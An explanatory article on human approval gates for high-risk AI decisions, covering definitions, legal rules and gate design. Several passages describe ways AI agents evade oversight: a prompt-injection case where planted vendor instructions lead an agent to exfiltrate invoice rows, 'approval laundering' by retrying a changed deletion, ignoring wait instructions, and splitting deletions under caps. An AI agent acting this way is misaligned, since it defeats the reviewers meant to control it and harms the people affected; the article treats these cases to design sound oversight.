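# Human approval gates for high-risk AI decisions and their use after incidents

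## What an approval gate is

An approval gate is a point in a process where an AI system's output cannot take effect until an authorised person approves it. This person, called the reviewer, can also change or reject the output. Organisations use gates for high-risk decisions, meaning those that can seriously harm someone's health, safety, rights, livelihood or property, or cause damage that is hard to undo. For example, when an AI system predicts safety risks from patient data in a clinical trial, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend in *AI and Human Oversight* that a researcher approve, modify or reject what the system proposes.

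In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency uses a model to search its records for people who may no longer qualify for support. Each month the model proposes 10,000 payment suspensions. Of these, 300 (3%) are wrong because the person still qualifies and would lose money the agency owes them. Nothing in the model's output distinguishes these 300 from the 9,700 correct suspensions.

### One output, four moments

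One of the model's 10,000 proposals is an instruction to stop a claimant's payment scheduled for next Friday. A person can act on that instruction at four moments.

An approval gate holds an AI system's decision until a person approves it. For example, a benefits agency can hold an AI system's instruction to stop a claimant's payments in a queue until a caseworker opens the file and approves it. If the caseworker is ill that week, the instruction stays in the queue and the claimant still receives the money.

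Alternatively, the agency can let the instruction run while a supervisor watches. The payment system will then suspend the payment at midnight on Thursday unless the supervisor cancels the suspension. If the supervisor is ill and nobody cancels it, the payment stops, whereas with an approval gate it would continue.

A later check comes after that Friday. A team samples last month's suspensions, finds that the model misreads seasonal earnings, and has the fault corrected. The correction helps next month's claimants, but this claimant has already missed a payment, and the suspension stands unless the team also reopens their file.

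The complaint comes last, and it helps only claimants who make one. The claimant has to notice the missing money, work out whom to write to and ask the agency to reverse the decision. If the appeal succeeds, the claimant receives the arrears, perhaps weeks after the rent was due.

Only the caseworker's approval is a gate, because it is the only one of the four arrangements in which the output waits if nobody acts. In the other three, it goes ahead. Making outputs wait adds work and delay. A gate in front of every suspension requires 10,000 human decisions a month, and it holds up correct suspensions along with wrong ones.

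### In the loop and on the loop

The caseworker at the gate is commonly called a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act before each decision, or each decision of a given kind, takes effect. The supervisor with the cancel button is called a human on the loop, meaning a person who watches the system act by itself and can step in.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the vague metaphor of a human "in the loop" with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper calls the first role a gate and the second a switch. The difference is easy to miss because older scales of automation treat it as one small step among many. On the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens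 published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so it does not act if the human doesn't respond. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and proceeds if the human doesn't respond.

Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become. They are less clear about batches. They class decisions released only after a batch review as on the loop with a delay, because the reviewer can still intervene before any decision takes effect. But under their own rule about sign-off, the signature is a gate if the organisation holds the batch until somebody signs. If the batch goes out at a set time with or without a signature, the reviewer has only a veto. An agency that advertises "human review before release" could be using either arrangement.

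Everyday usage is looser still. The glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term to any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention. That would cover the caseworker, the supervisor and probably the team that samples old cases. A system can therefore have "a human in the loop" even if nobody has to approve anything.

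The label also usually applies to a kind of decision, not a whole system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic by itself. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a similar mix in drug safety, where an AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects and sends a person any report it cannot handle, such as one whose seriousness is in doubt. They classify this as human on the loop, but by the causal test, each report that cannot proceed until the person resolves it goes through a gate. Many working systems probably have gates for only some of their outputs.

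Whether a gate counts as human oversight is disputed. Baum and Laux reserve the term for someone "on the loop", who stands outside the process and is prepared and empowered to reduce its risks substantially. In their view, a reviewer at a gate is part of the process, and one who approves everything provides no oversight. They add that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory gate does. That is plausible, but it compares a good version of one arrangement with a bad version of the other. When a decision does harm on the day it takes effect, as stopping a payment can, a gate still has the advantage that cases awaiting review do not harm claimants, even if reviewers fall behind.

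### Later checks, appeals and testing

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied a check made after the AI had responded. For three months, eight tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that chatted with 159 students about their exercises for a statistics lecture. The tutors read anonymised logs after the students had seen the answers, looked for undesirable behaviour and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The team updated the model with this feedback only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the feedback's quality before exposing students to changes based on it. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. A reviewer at a gate can be sure of affecting the immediate case, because rejecting an output stops it.

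An audit is a more formal, later check in which someone re-examines past decisions or verifies that an organisation followed the law and its own rules. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. A gate operates in real time, on one case. Audits belong to the systemic and compliance layers, where an auditor can compare thousands of cases and find patterns that wouldn't be visible in any single one.

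Like gates, appeals concern single cases, but they put the burden on the person harmed. The process requires the agency's caseworker to examine a suspension, whereas an appeals officer examines only those that somebody has noticed, understood and had the energy to contest.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes human involvement during a system's design, while it runs, and in hindsight when people inspect its failures. Testing before release belongs to the design stage. The agency might run its model on last year's closed cases and learn that 3% of the proposals were wrong. Managers could use that figure to decide whether to build a gate or abandon the model, but not to identify which 300 of next month's claimants the model will get wrong. Testing also covers less of a system's possible behaviour as systems become more flexible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents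 Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make this point about AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost more than most organisations that deploy agents can afford.

### Where the idea comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person's job was different in each.

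In the approach that comes from aviation, a person is there to prevent unintended harm while automation does the routine work. The best-known warning in this tradition is Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are least ready to intervene when they most need to.

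The idea of authorisation comes from work on weapons, which is the closest precedent for the approval gate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three groups. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons act under an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons act without any human input. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, installed for testing along the border with North Korea in 2010, belonged to the first group in its normal mode. It detected people by heat and motion and alerted a command centre, where soldiers decided whether to fire.

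Defences against incoming rockets were harder to classify. Israel's Iron Dome sends an operator a recommended response within a split second of detecting a threat, and the operator must decide almost at once whether to fire. For the American C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, a US Army publication described an operator who certifies the target, which sounds like a gate. But the military analyst Peter Singer described the same operator as having only a veto, with half a second to use it and little inclination to overrule the machine. Human Rights Watch connected this reluctance with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision was too limited to make a practical difference, so the worry that an approval might be a formality is at least as old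 as these definitions.

Machine learning researchers used the phrase for active learning, in which a system in training repeatedly selects the examples it is least certain about for a person to label. The labels improve the model, and no decision about anyone's life has to depend on them.

With AI agents, one person now does all three jobs. Someone who approves an agent's next step is expected to prevent harm and authorise the action, and the developer may then use the approval as training data. Mitchell and colleagues see a danger in this combination because, if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training can favour outputs that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

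### Incidents, remediation and the claims for gates

Some organisations build a gate before anything has gone wrong. Others add one after an AI incident, an event in which the use or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, includes near harm as well as harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. If a caseworker stops a wrongful suspension, the agency could record it as an incident under the wider definition but as a hazard under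 the OECD's. An agency that counts near misses as incidents may therefore report more incidents once its gate begins to work.

Whether an approval gate helps also depends on the cause of the incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or tampering with its training data, from harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI. The agency's 300 errors are malfunctions. An approval gate is mainly a remedy for malfunctions, where a person can see that an output is wrong.

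Remediation means stopping the harm after an incident, repairing it and preventing it from recurring. In human rights practice, the term concerns the people harmed. The UNGP Reporting Framework, a guide to the United Nations principles on business and human rights, lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation and guarantees that the harm will not recur among its forms. Shift, an organisation that works on business and human rights, points out that in audits of working conditions "remediation" usually means action to stop a breach from happening again.

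Real responses combine these elements. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of what organisations did after AI incidents, distinguishes between containment, investigation, recourse for users, and the restriction or withdrawal of a system. When Microsoft's AI research team accidentally exposed internal data, the company contained the problem by revoking the access token, then investigated the possible impact. The benefits agency might switch off automatic suspensions, repay the people it had wronged and add a gate. The gate would serve only the last purpose of remediation, preventing a recurrence, and would not help people who had already lost payments.

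The case for approval gates rests on three claims. The first is that gates stop errors, meaning that reviewers can find the 300 wrong suspensions without also blocking many of the 9,700 correct ones. The second is that gates work only when combined with prioritisation, which determines which outputs go to a reviewer and in what order, and monitoring, which continuously measures the system and its reviewers. The third is that adding a gate after an incident restores the trust of affected customers, staff and regulators. Each claim needs its own evidence. Reviewers might catch most of the errors while claimants, who never see the gate, still distrust the agency. Claimants might also be reassured by a gate that catches almost nothing.

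## Which decisions need a person's approval

Gates add work and delay, so an organisation has to choose which outputs to hold for approval. Official and technical guidance mostly uses the same few tests: how severe the harm from a wrong output would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the output affects someone's rights, how many people it affects, and whether anyone would notice the error later.

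We can try them on two invented examples. The first is the benefits agency's decision to suspend payments. In the second, an AI agent that maintains a company's servers has instructions to cut storage costs. It finds a database that nobody has opened for 90 days, assumes it is a leftover copy and prepares the command to delete it. The database actually holds payroll records that the accountants open once a year.

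### Applying the tests

A missed payment can mean unpaid rent, and the harm is worst for people without savings. American courts have long treated this as a reason to require review before payments stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let an agency stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The severity of the deletion is harder to judge because it depends on what the database contains, and the same command could delete payroll records or junk.

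The agency can pay arrears but cannot undo an eviction. The company can restore its database if it has a backup. If it keeps backups for 30 days, somebody has to notice the deletion within that time. The accountants will notice in January. A claimant notices within days, but the agency may never find out, because a claimant who believes the suspension letter has no reason to complain. Kandikatla and Radeljić use a stricter version of this test, which is whether someone could detect the error before it does harm, and both decisions fail it.

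The rights test gives a different result from the other tests. The suspension takes away money the claimant is legally entitled to, whatever the sum. The deletion doesn't directly change anyone's legal position, although an employee may later need those records to prove what they earned. An organisation that looked only at rights would probably let the agent delete the records without a person's approval.

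The two decisions also differ in how many people they affect. A suspension affects one household, while the deletion affects everyone in the database. If the company has 4,000 employees, one careful approval protects all of them. The agency's reviewers have to open 10,000 files to protect 300 people. Both decisions need a gate under these tests, but the company's gate takes far less review work for each person it protects.

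### Turning the tests into a rating

Kandikatla and Radeljić rate a decision's risk by combining the consequence of getting it wrong with the AI system's influence, which is how much weight its output carries beside other evidence. Bank lending is high on both, so they want a loan officer to keep final authority. A model that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequences, and a teacher or counsellor should review its output before anyone acts. Appointment scheduling is low to medium risk and can run under supervision.

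Using the model's influence to rate risk is circular. If the agency adds a caseworker who weighs other evidence, the model has less influence, which lowers the risk rating that justified adding the caseworker.

Canada's federal government uses a points system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The topics of the impact questions include rights, health, economic interests, reversibility and duration. The final percentage puts a system on one of four levels. Under the version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force in April 2024, systems on the two lower levels could decide without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision on the two higher levels.

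The scoring gives the impact questions at most 52 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A department that does not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option, so a system looks safer when the department knows less about it. Mitigation can also lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score, and the system drops to Level II with a score of 45%. Under the 2024 text, that would have removed the need for a human decision, although a wrong decision would hurt the client just as much.

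### The lines in European law

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the listed uses count as high-risk. The agency's model falls under one of them, which covers evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. The server agent would usually fall outside the list, unless it worked as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The Act also counts AI as high-risk in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

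These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in service when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launched a suspension model in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could run it for almost three years before the duties applied.

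Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, which they can do without approving each output, so a high-risk label does not automatically require an approval gate. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III, and a provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by requiring a reviewer. The guidelines are not binding, but this reading avoids the circularity in Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix.

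Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a caseworker genuinely makes each decision, Article 22 does not apply, but the model's classification under the AI Act stays the same. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

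### American rules

US law has no equivalent general list. For federal agencies, the main text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It replaced the previous administration's several risk levels with a single "high-impact" category. According to ML Strategies (2025), a Washington consultancy, this category includes decisions about civil rights, health and safety, and access to education, housing, insurance, credit and jobs. To count as high-impact, the AI output must be "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety (quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They can waive some of the controls, but the think tank Brookings says they must disclose any waiver publicly.

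Rules from California's privacy regulator took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements on those tools. Significant decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. The requirements apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so, as with Article 22, enough human involvement exempts a decision. Businesses must generally let consumers opt out of the automated process, unless they offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. California therefore allows human review after a decision instead of requiring approval beforehand.

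California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring an approval gate. It bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide whether the care is medically necessary.

The three rules would not cover a state benefits agency, because it is not a federal agency, a business or a health insurer. *Goldberg* would still entitle people on need-based welfare to a hearing before their payments stopped.

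The most specific guidance for the server agent comes from industry. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for financial transactions, messages to outsiders and data deletion. It also warns that when every action is sent to a person, reviewers rubber-stamp them, approving without examination.

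### Scores that settle the outcome

Many AI systems formally only give advice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on one in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

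The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

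It is less clear how to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. The important question is whether the result would have been different had the score been wrong. The rate of agreement is a poor guide by itself. At the benefits agency, 97% of the proposed suspensions are correct, so a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, while a reviewer who never opened a file would approve 100%.

In applying the AI Act, the European Commission looks at what a system produces. General background, such as a reference to the relevant law, can count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation on a case cannot, because it plays a decisive part in the decision. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. A system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is also high-risk, even though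 a case handler then investigates, because the flag can itself lead to delay or suspension. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is similarly broad and includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

Recruitment shows why the position of an approval gate matters. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring process in which software scores applicants and ranks them into a shortlist, and recruiters make the final choice. The recruiters' approval protects against a bad hire but doesn't help a good applicant whom the software ranked too low for a recruiter to see. A gate meant to protect applicants has to be at the shortlist, because that is where such an applicant is rejected.

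### Small decisions that add up

Suppose the agency's software also adjusts housing supplements, and a fault takes $4 a month from each of 200,000 people. Nobody would require a reviewer to approve a $4 change, but the losses total $800,000 a month, and the people affected are unlikely to appeal over such a small amount.

The AI Act covers only some kinds of accumulation. The Commission's guidelines treat linked components, including AI agents working together, as one system if their joint output influences an individual decision. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. This approach does not add up small losses across many people, although benefit adjustments like these would already be high-risk because of their subject.

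A gate can still work here if a person approves the rule instead of each result. Before the software applies a new formula, someone reviews its total effect and a sample of cases, then approves it. Agents raise the same problem. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a database could still delete its records one at a time, with each deletion treated as a minor change. AWS suggests considering how often an agent makes a request, as well as the type of action, when classifying risk. It also allows a reviewer to approve a pattern of routine operations once, provided the permission is narrow and revocable, but advises against blanket permission for a whole type of operation. Another option is to cap the total, so that an agent must wait for a person's approval after deleting, say, 100 records in a day.

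### When waiting does the harm

An approval gate is safe only if delaying the decision is safe. Delaying a suspension usually is, at least for the claimant. If the agency put the same gate on new claims, a backlog would leave eligible people without money.

Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or sort patients by urgency. Mistakes in these systems can kill people, but so can waiting for a person's approval. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that oversight can slow urgent decisions, yet they list collision avoidance in self-driving cars among the actions that need human confirmation or strict human authority. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 56 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to confirm, so it should brake without waiting for confirmation.

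In such cases, it is often better to let the protective action go ahead without approval and require approval to withhold it. A system could send an ambulance immediately but need a person's approval to decide that a caller doesn't need one. SB 1120 works somewhat like this, because it bans AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care. The statute it amended also sets deadlines for insurers' decisions, with shorter ones when a patient's health is in serious danger, so the physician's review cannot go on indefinitely.

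For less urgent decisions, a rough calculation helps. A gate is worth having if

error rate × catch rate × harm from one wrong output > cost of review + cost of delay

where the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop, and both costs are averages per output. Correct outputs that reviewers wrongly block would add a further cost on the right. Suppose a wrongful suspension does $2,000 of harm and reviewers catch half of the errors. With 3% of proposals wrong, the gate prevents $30 of harm per file. At $40 an hour, that pays for 45 minutes of a caseworker's time.

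Delay can make the gate cost more than it saves. If the gate delays each correct suspension by a week, and the agency pays out $100 it does not owe in that time, the delay costs an average of $97 per file, more than three times the benefit. If the caseworker finishes before the next payment date, the delay costs nothing. Money is also an incomplete measure, because $100 matters more to a tenant behind on rent than to the agency, and people keep their legal entitlements even when protecting them is expensive.

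The server agent is an easier case. If 1% of its proposed deletions are wrong, each wrong deletion costs $500,000, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, the gate prevents an average of $2,500 of loss per proposed deletion. Each review requires a few minutes' work and another day of storage.

### Consequence or confidence

Some organisations place gates based on the harm a wrong output would do. Others use the chance of error, the other part of the calculation above, and send a person the outputs about which the model is least confident.

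Writing for the IAPP, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim argue that the need for human review should depend on a decision's consequences. They would have a person review decisions with financial, legal or health-related outcomes, such as approving a reimbursement, but not the output of a chatbot that helps people find a form. They add that review can make results worse when little is at stake. For example, a person correcting an automatic photo enhancer is likely to introduce errors. An organisation can apply this test before the system runs, and a regulator can check it without access to the model. The AI Act follows this approach by basing its exemptions on the task the system performs, so a suspension model that is wrong once in 10,000 cases is in the same class as one that is wrong 300 times.

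The argument for choosing cases by the model's confidence is that choosing them by consequence sends too many correct decisions to review. All 10,000 suspensions are serious, so the agency has to review all of them, and 9,700 of those reviews will find nothing wrong. Suppose 240 of the 300 errors fell among the 2,000 proposals with the lowest confidence scores. By reviewing only that fifth of the files, caseworkers could see 80% of the errors and spend five times as long on each file.

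This works only if the model indicates low confidence in the outputs it gets wrong. The agency's model doesn't, because nothing in the output marks the 300 wrong proposals. Agents also pose a security problem. AWS warns against letting a language model make the final decision on how risky a request is if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because an attacker could plant text that makes a dangerous action look routine. It recommends fixed rules, with the model's risk assessment as an optional addition.

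Whether a decision needs a person's approval should depend more on its possible consequences than on the AI's confidence. Confidence is more useful for deciding how reviewers divide their time among the decisions that need approval. When the possible loss is large enough, even an accurate confidence score cannot replace approval. For example, suppose a server agent is 99.9% sure that a database is junk, and that confidence is accurate. If being wrong means deleting the only copy of something worth $5 million, the expected loss is still $5,000, far more than it costs to have an engineer look first.

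## How a gate is built

An organisation that requires an engineer to review database deletions needs a mechanism that holds each deletion for review. The mechanism needs a trigger, a hold, evidence for the reviewer, a reviewer with real choices, a rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond, a link between the approval and the exact action, and a record. If any of these is missing, a harmful action can take effect despite the reviewer.

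### The trigger

The trigger is the rule that determines whether an output must wait for human approval. If the trigger misses an output, nobody reviews that output. The benefits agency can simply hold every instruction that stops a payment, but an AI agent with hundreds of possible actions needs a more complicated rule.

*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a system that controls AI agents on a platform for managing chain businesses. It gives each task a risk score between 0 and 1. The type of operation counts for 35% of the score, the number of business objects affected for 25%, whether the task crosses boundaries between brands or locations for 25%, and the recent failure rate of similar tasks for 15%. By this formula, the server agent's deletion would score little more than 0.35, well under 0.60, the upper limit of the middle level of checking. The payroll database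 counts as one object, although it holds the records of 4,000 people.

Tasks can also become riskier after they start. AgentRunner raises the level of checking if the agent chooses a tool that changes data or if the task spreads to more of the business, and the agent doing the work cannot lower it again. The level rose in about 8% of tasks. Without such a rule, an agent could start with a harmless search and later delete data, even though nobody had rated the risk of the deletion.

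### The hold

An agent can ignore an instruction to wait for approval and call the tool anyway, so the instruction alone can't guarantee that the action is held. In AgentRunner, every action must pass through the ToolGateway, the agents' only route to other systems. When the gateway rates an action as medium or high risk, it stops the task and marks it "pending approval". It saves this state to a checkpoint, and after a restart the system rebuilds the task from the checkpoint alone. If the state existed only in memory, a restart could lose the request or start the task again with no record that it was awaiting approval.

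AWS describes a similar arrangement in which the workflow issues a token and pauses until an approval application returns it. On one AWS service, however, the session ends after 15 minutes if the wait blocks the agent's health check.

The hold also has to cover whatever follows from the action. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends a change to a high-risk drug. Until a clinician approves the change in writing, the system generates no order and sends the pharmacy no message. Similarly, the benefits agency would have to hold the letter telling the claimant that payments have stopped.

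Pan and Hou tested AgentRunner on 537 real tasks. High-risk operations went ahead without review 12.8% of the time with an uncontrolled agent and 0.5% of the time with the full system. These figures include reviews by a second AI model and don't measure whether the reviewer was right.

### The evidence

A reviewer who sees only the proposed action has nothing to check it against. AWS recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. Reviewers should treat the reasoning with some caution because it comes from the system they are checking. If a benefits model mistakes six weeks of harvest wages for a permanent job, its explanation that the claimant earns too much will be consistent with that mistake. To catch the error, the caseworker needs evidence the model did not write, such as the employer's wage reports.

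*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen designed around independent evidence. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file, report.csv, to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A normal approval prompt does not show the earlier step, in which the agent copied the raw rows into the file.

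Their software records what the agent does and tracks which files came from which data, without relying on the agent's own account. The screen shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and a short statement of the combined effect. In this case, the effect is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The team tested it on 80 volunteers, who each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful.

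| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

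Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on links across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

Independent evidence also depends on complete recording. In a separate test, the software flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and marked six as "unknown". When it could observe only part of the agent's activity, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86% to 64%. Without the "unknown" mark, a reviewer could take missing evidence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

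For some actions, the best evidence is a preview. AgentRunner's tools can do a dry run, which shows what an action would do without doing it. A dry run of the server agent's deletion could list the tables inside the database, and an engineer who saw one called "payroll" would probably stop.

### The reviewer

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

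A reviewer who lacks competence can miss an error even with all the right evidence. In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests that organisations test future reviewers by having the system make deliberate errors in a test environment and seeing whether the reviewers notice. Reviewers can also lack knowledge for reasons outside their control. Punzi and colleagues warn that when a recruitment system relies on another company's model, missing technical information can make it hard for the employer to oversee it.

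Independence means whoever proposes an action does not also approve it. AgentRunner applies this to software by giving the proposal, the review and the execution to separate processes. The agency can apply the same rule to its staff. A manager who has promised to cut spending by a certain amount has a reason to approve doubtful suspensions, and so does the analyst who built the model.

A gate's procedures can easily undermine the authority that reviewers have on paper. If caseworkers can approve a suspension by themselves but need a supervisor's signature to reject one, approval becomes the easier answer in every doubtful case.

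### The choices

Amazon's agent service has two ways to ask for confirmation. One shows the user the proposed function and its values and accepts a yes or a no. The other hands the whole action back to the application, which can change the values, run further checks or reject it.

Reviewers need to be able to change a proposed action when the model is only partly right. Suppose a claimant's recent earnings justify reducing a payment, but the model proposes stopping it. A caseworker who can only approve or reject the proposal must either withhold money the claimant is owed or overpay the claimant.

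Reviewers also need a way to say that they don't know, because otherwise an unsure caseworker has to guess. The AI reviewer in AgentRunner can approve, request a revision, reject, ask the user a question or escalate, and a human reviewer could have the same options.

However, a changed action is a new action and may need its own review. The agency might let caseworkers turn a suspension into a smaller deduction on their own but require further approval for any change that takes more money from the claimant.

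### When nobody answers

AWS recommends setting a time limit for approval, passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer or a manager, and then falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. Without a time limit, work can stall indefinitely. If the default were to proceed, actions would no longer need approval, and reviewers could only veto them.

Blocking a decision until someone approves it suits suspensions but not new claims, where the delay harms the claimant. For a new claim, the agency could keep passing the file to other staff until somebody decides, or make a provisional payment after a set number of days.

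Approval requests should also expire. AgentRunner keeps a task pending until a person responds, so the task survives restarts, but someone can also approve it three weeks later on old evidence. By then the claimant may have lost the job that made the suspension correct. It is safer to cancel the request at the deadline and have the model make a new proposal from current data.

The software should record expired requests separately from rejections. Otherwise, requests that expired because staff were ill would look like cases where the caseworkers thought the model was wrong.

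### Tying the approval to the action

An action can change after a user approves it. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Yang Wang on this problem, called "approval laundering". For example, an engineer might approve deleting a test database, but the command fails and the agent tries again with a different name. If the gate has recorded only that the engineer said yes, the second deletion goes through.

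To prevent an action from changing after approval, the gate can store the tool, the target and every value the reviewer saw, and compare them with the action just before it runs. Any difference cancels the approval. The gate should compare file contents as well as names, because an agent could change the contents of report.csv after the reviewer has approved sending it.

An approval should also work only once. AgentRunner gives each action a key so that it can detect duplicates when a task restarts or retries. Without the key, a network fault could lead the agency to deduct the same overpayment twice on one approval.

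### The record

AWS advises organisations to log the operation, who reviewed the request, when they received and answered it, what they decided and any escalation. AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. Without these records, the agency handling a claim could not tell the claimant on appeal who had decided it, and would have no data for monitoring its reviewers.

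Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Under Article 26, organisations must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for an agency whose claimants have a year to appeal.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

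- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

The provider must supply the system in a form that makes these things possible. A gate lets a reviewer override the system one case at a time but not stop it, because the model keeps sending new proposals after a caseworker rejects one. The agency therefore needs a separate way to switch the model off.

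AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, goes further than the Act. AESIA says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even when there are many. In its example of a system that proposes financial aid for families, a public official checks every amount.

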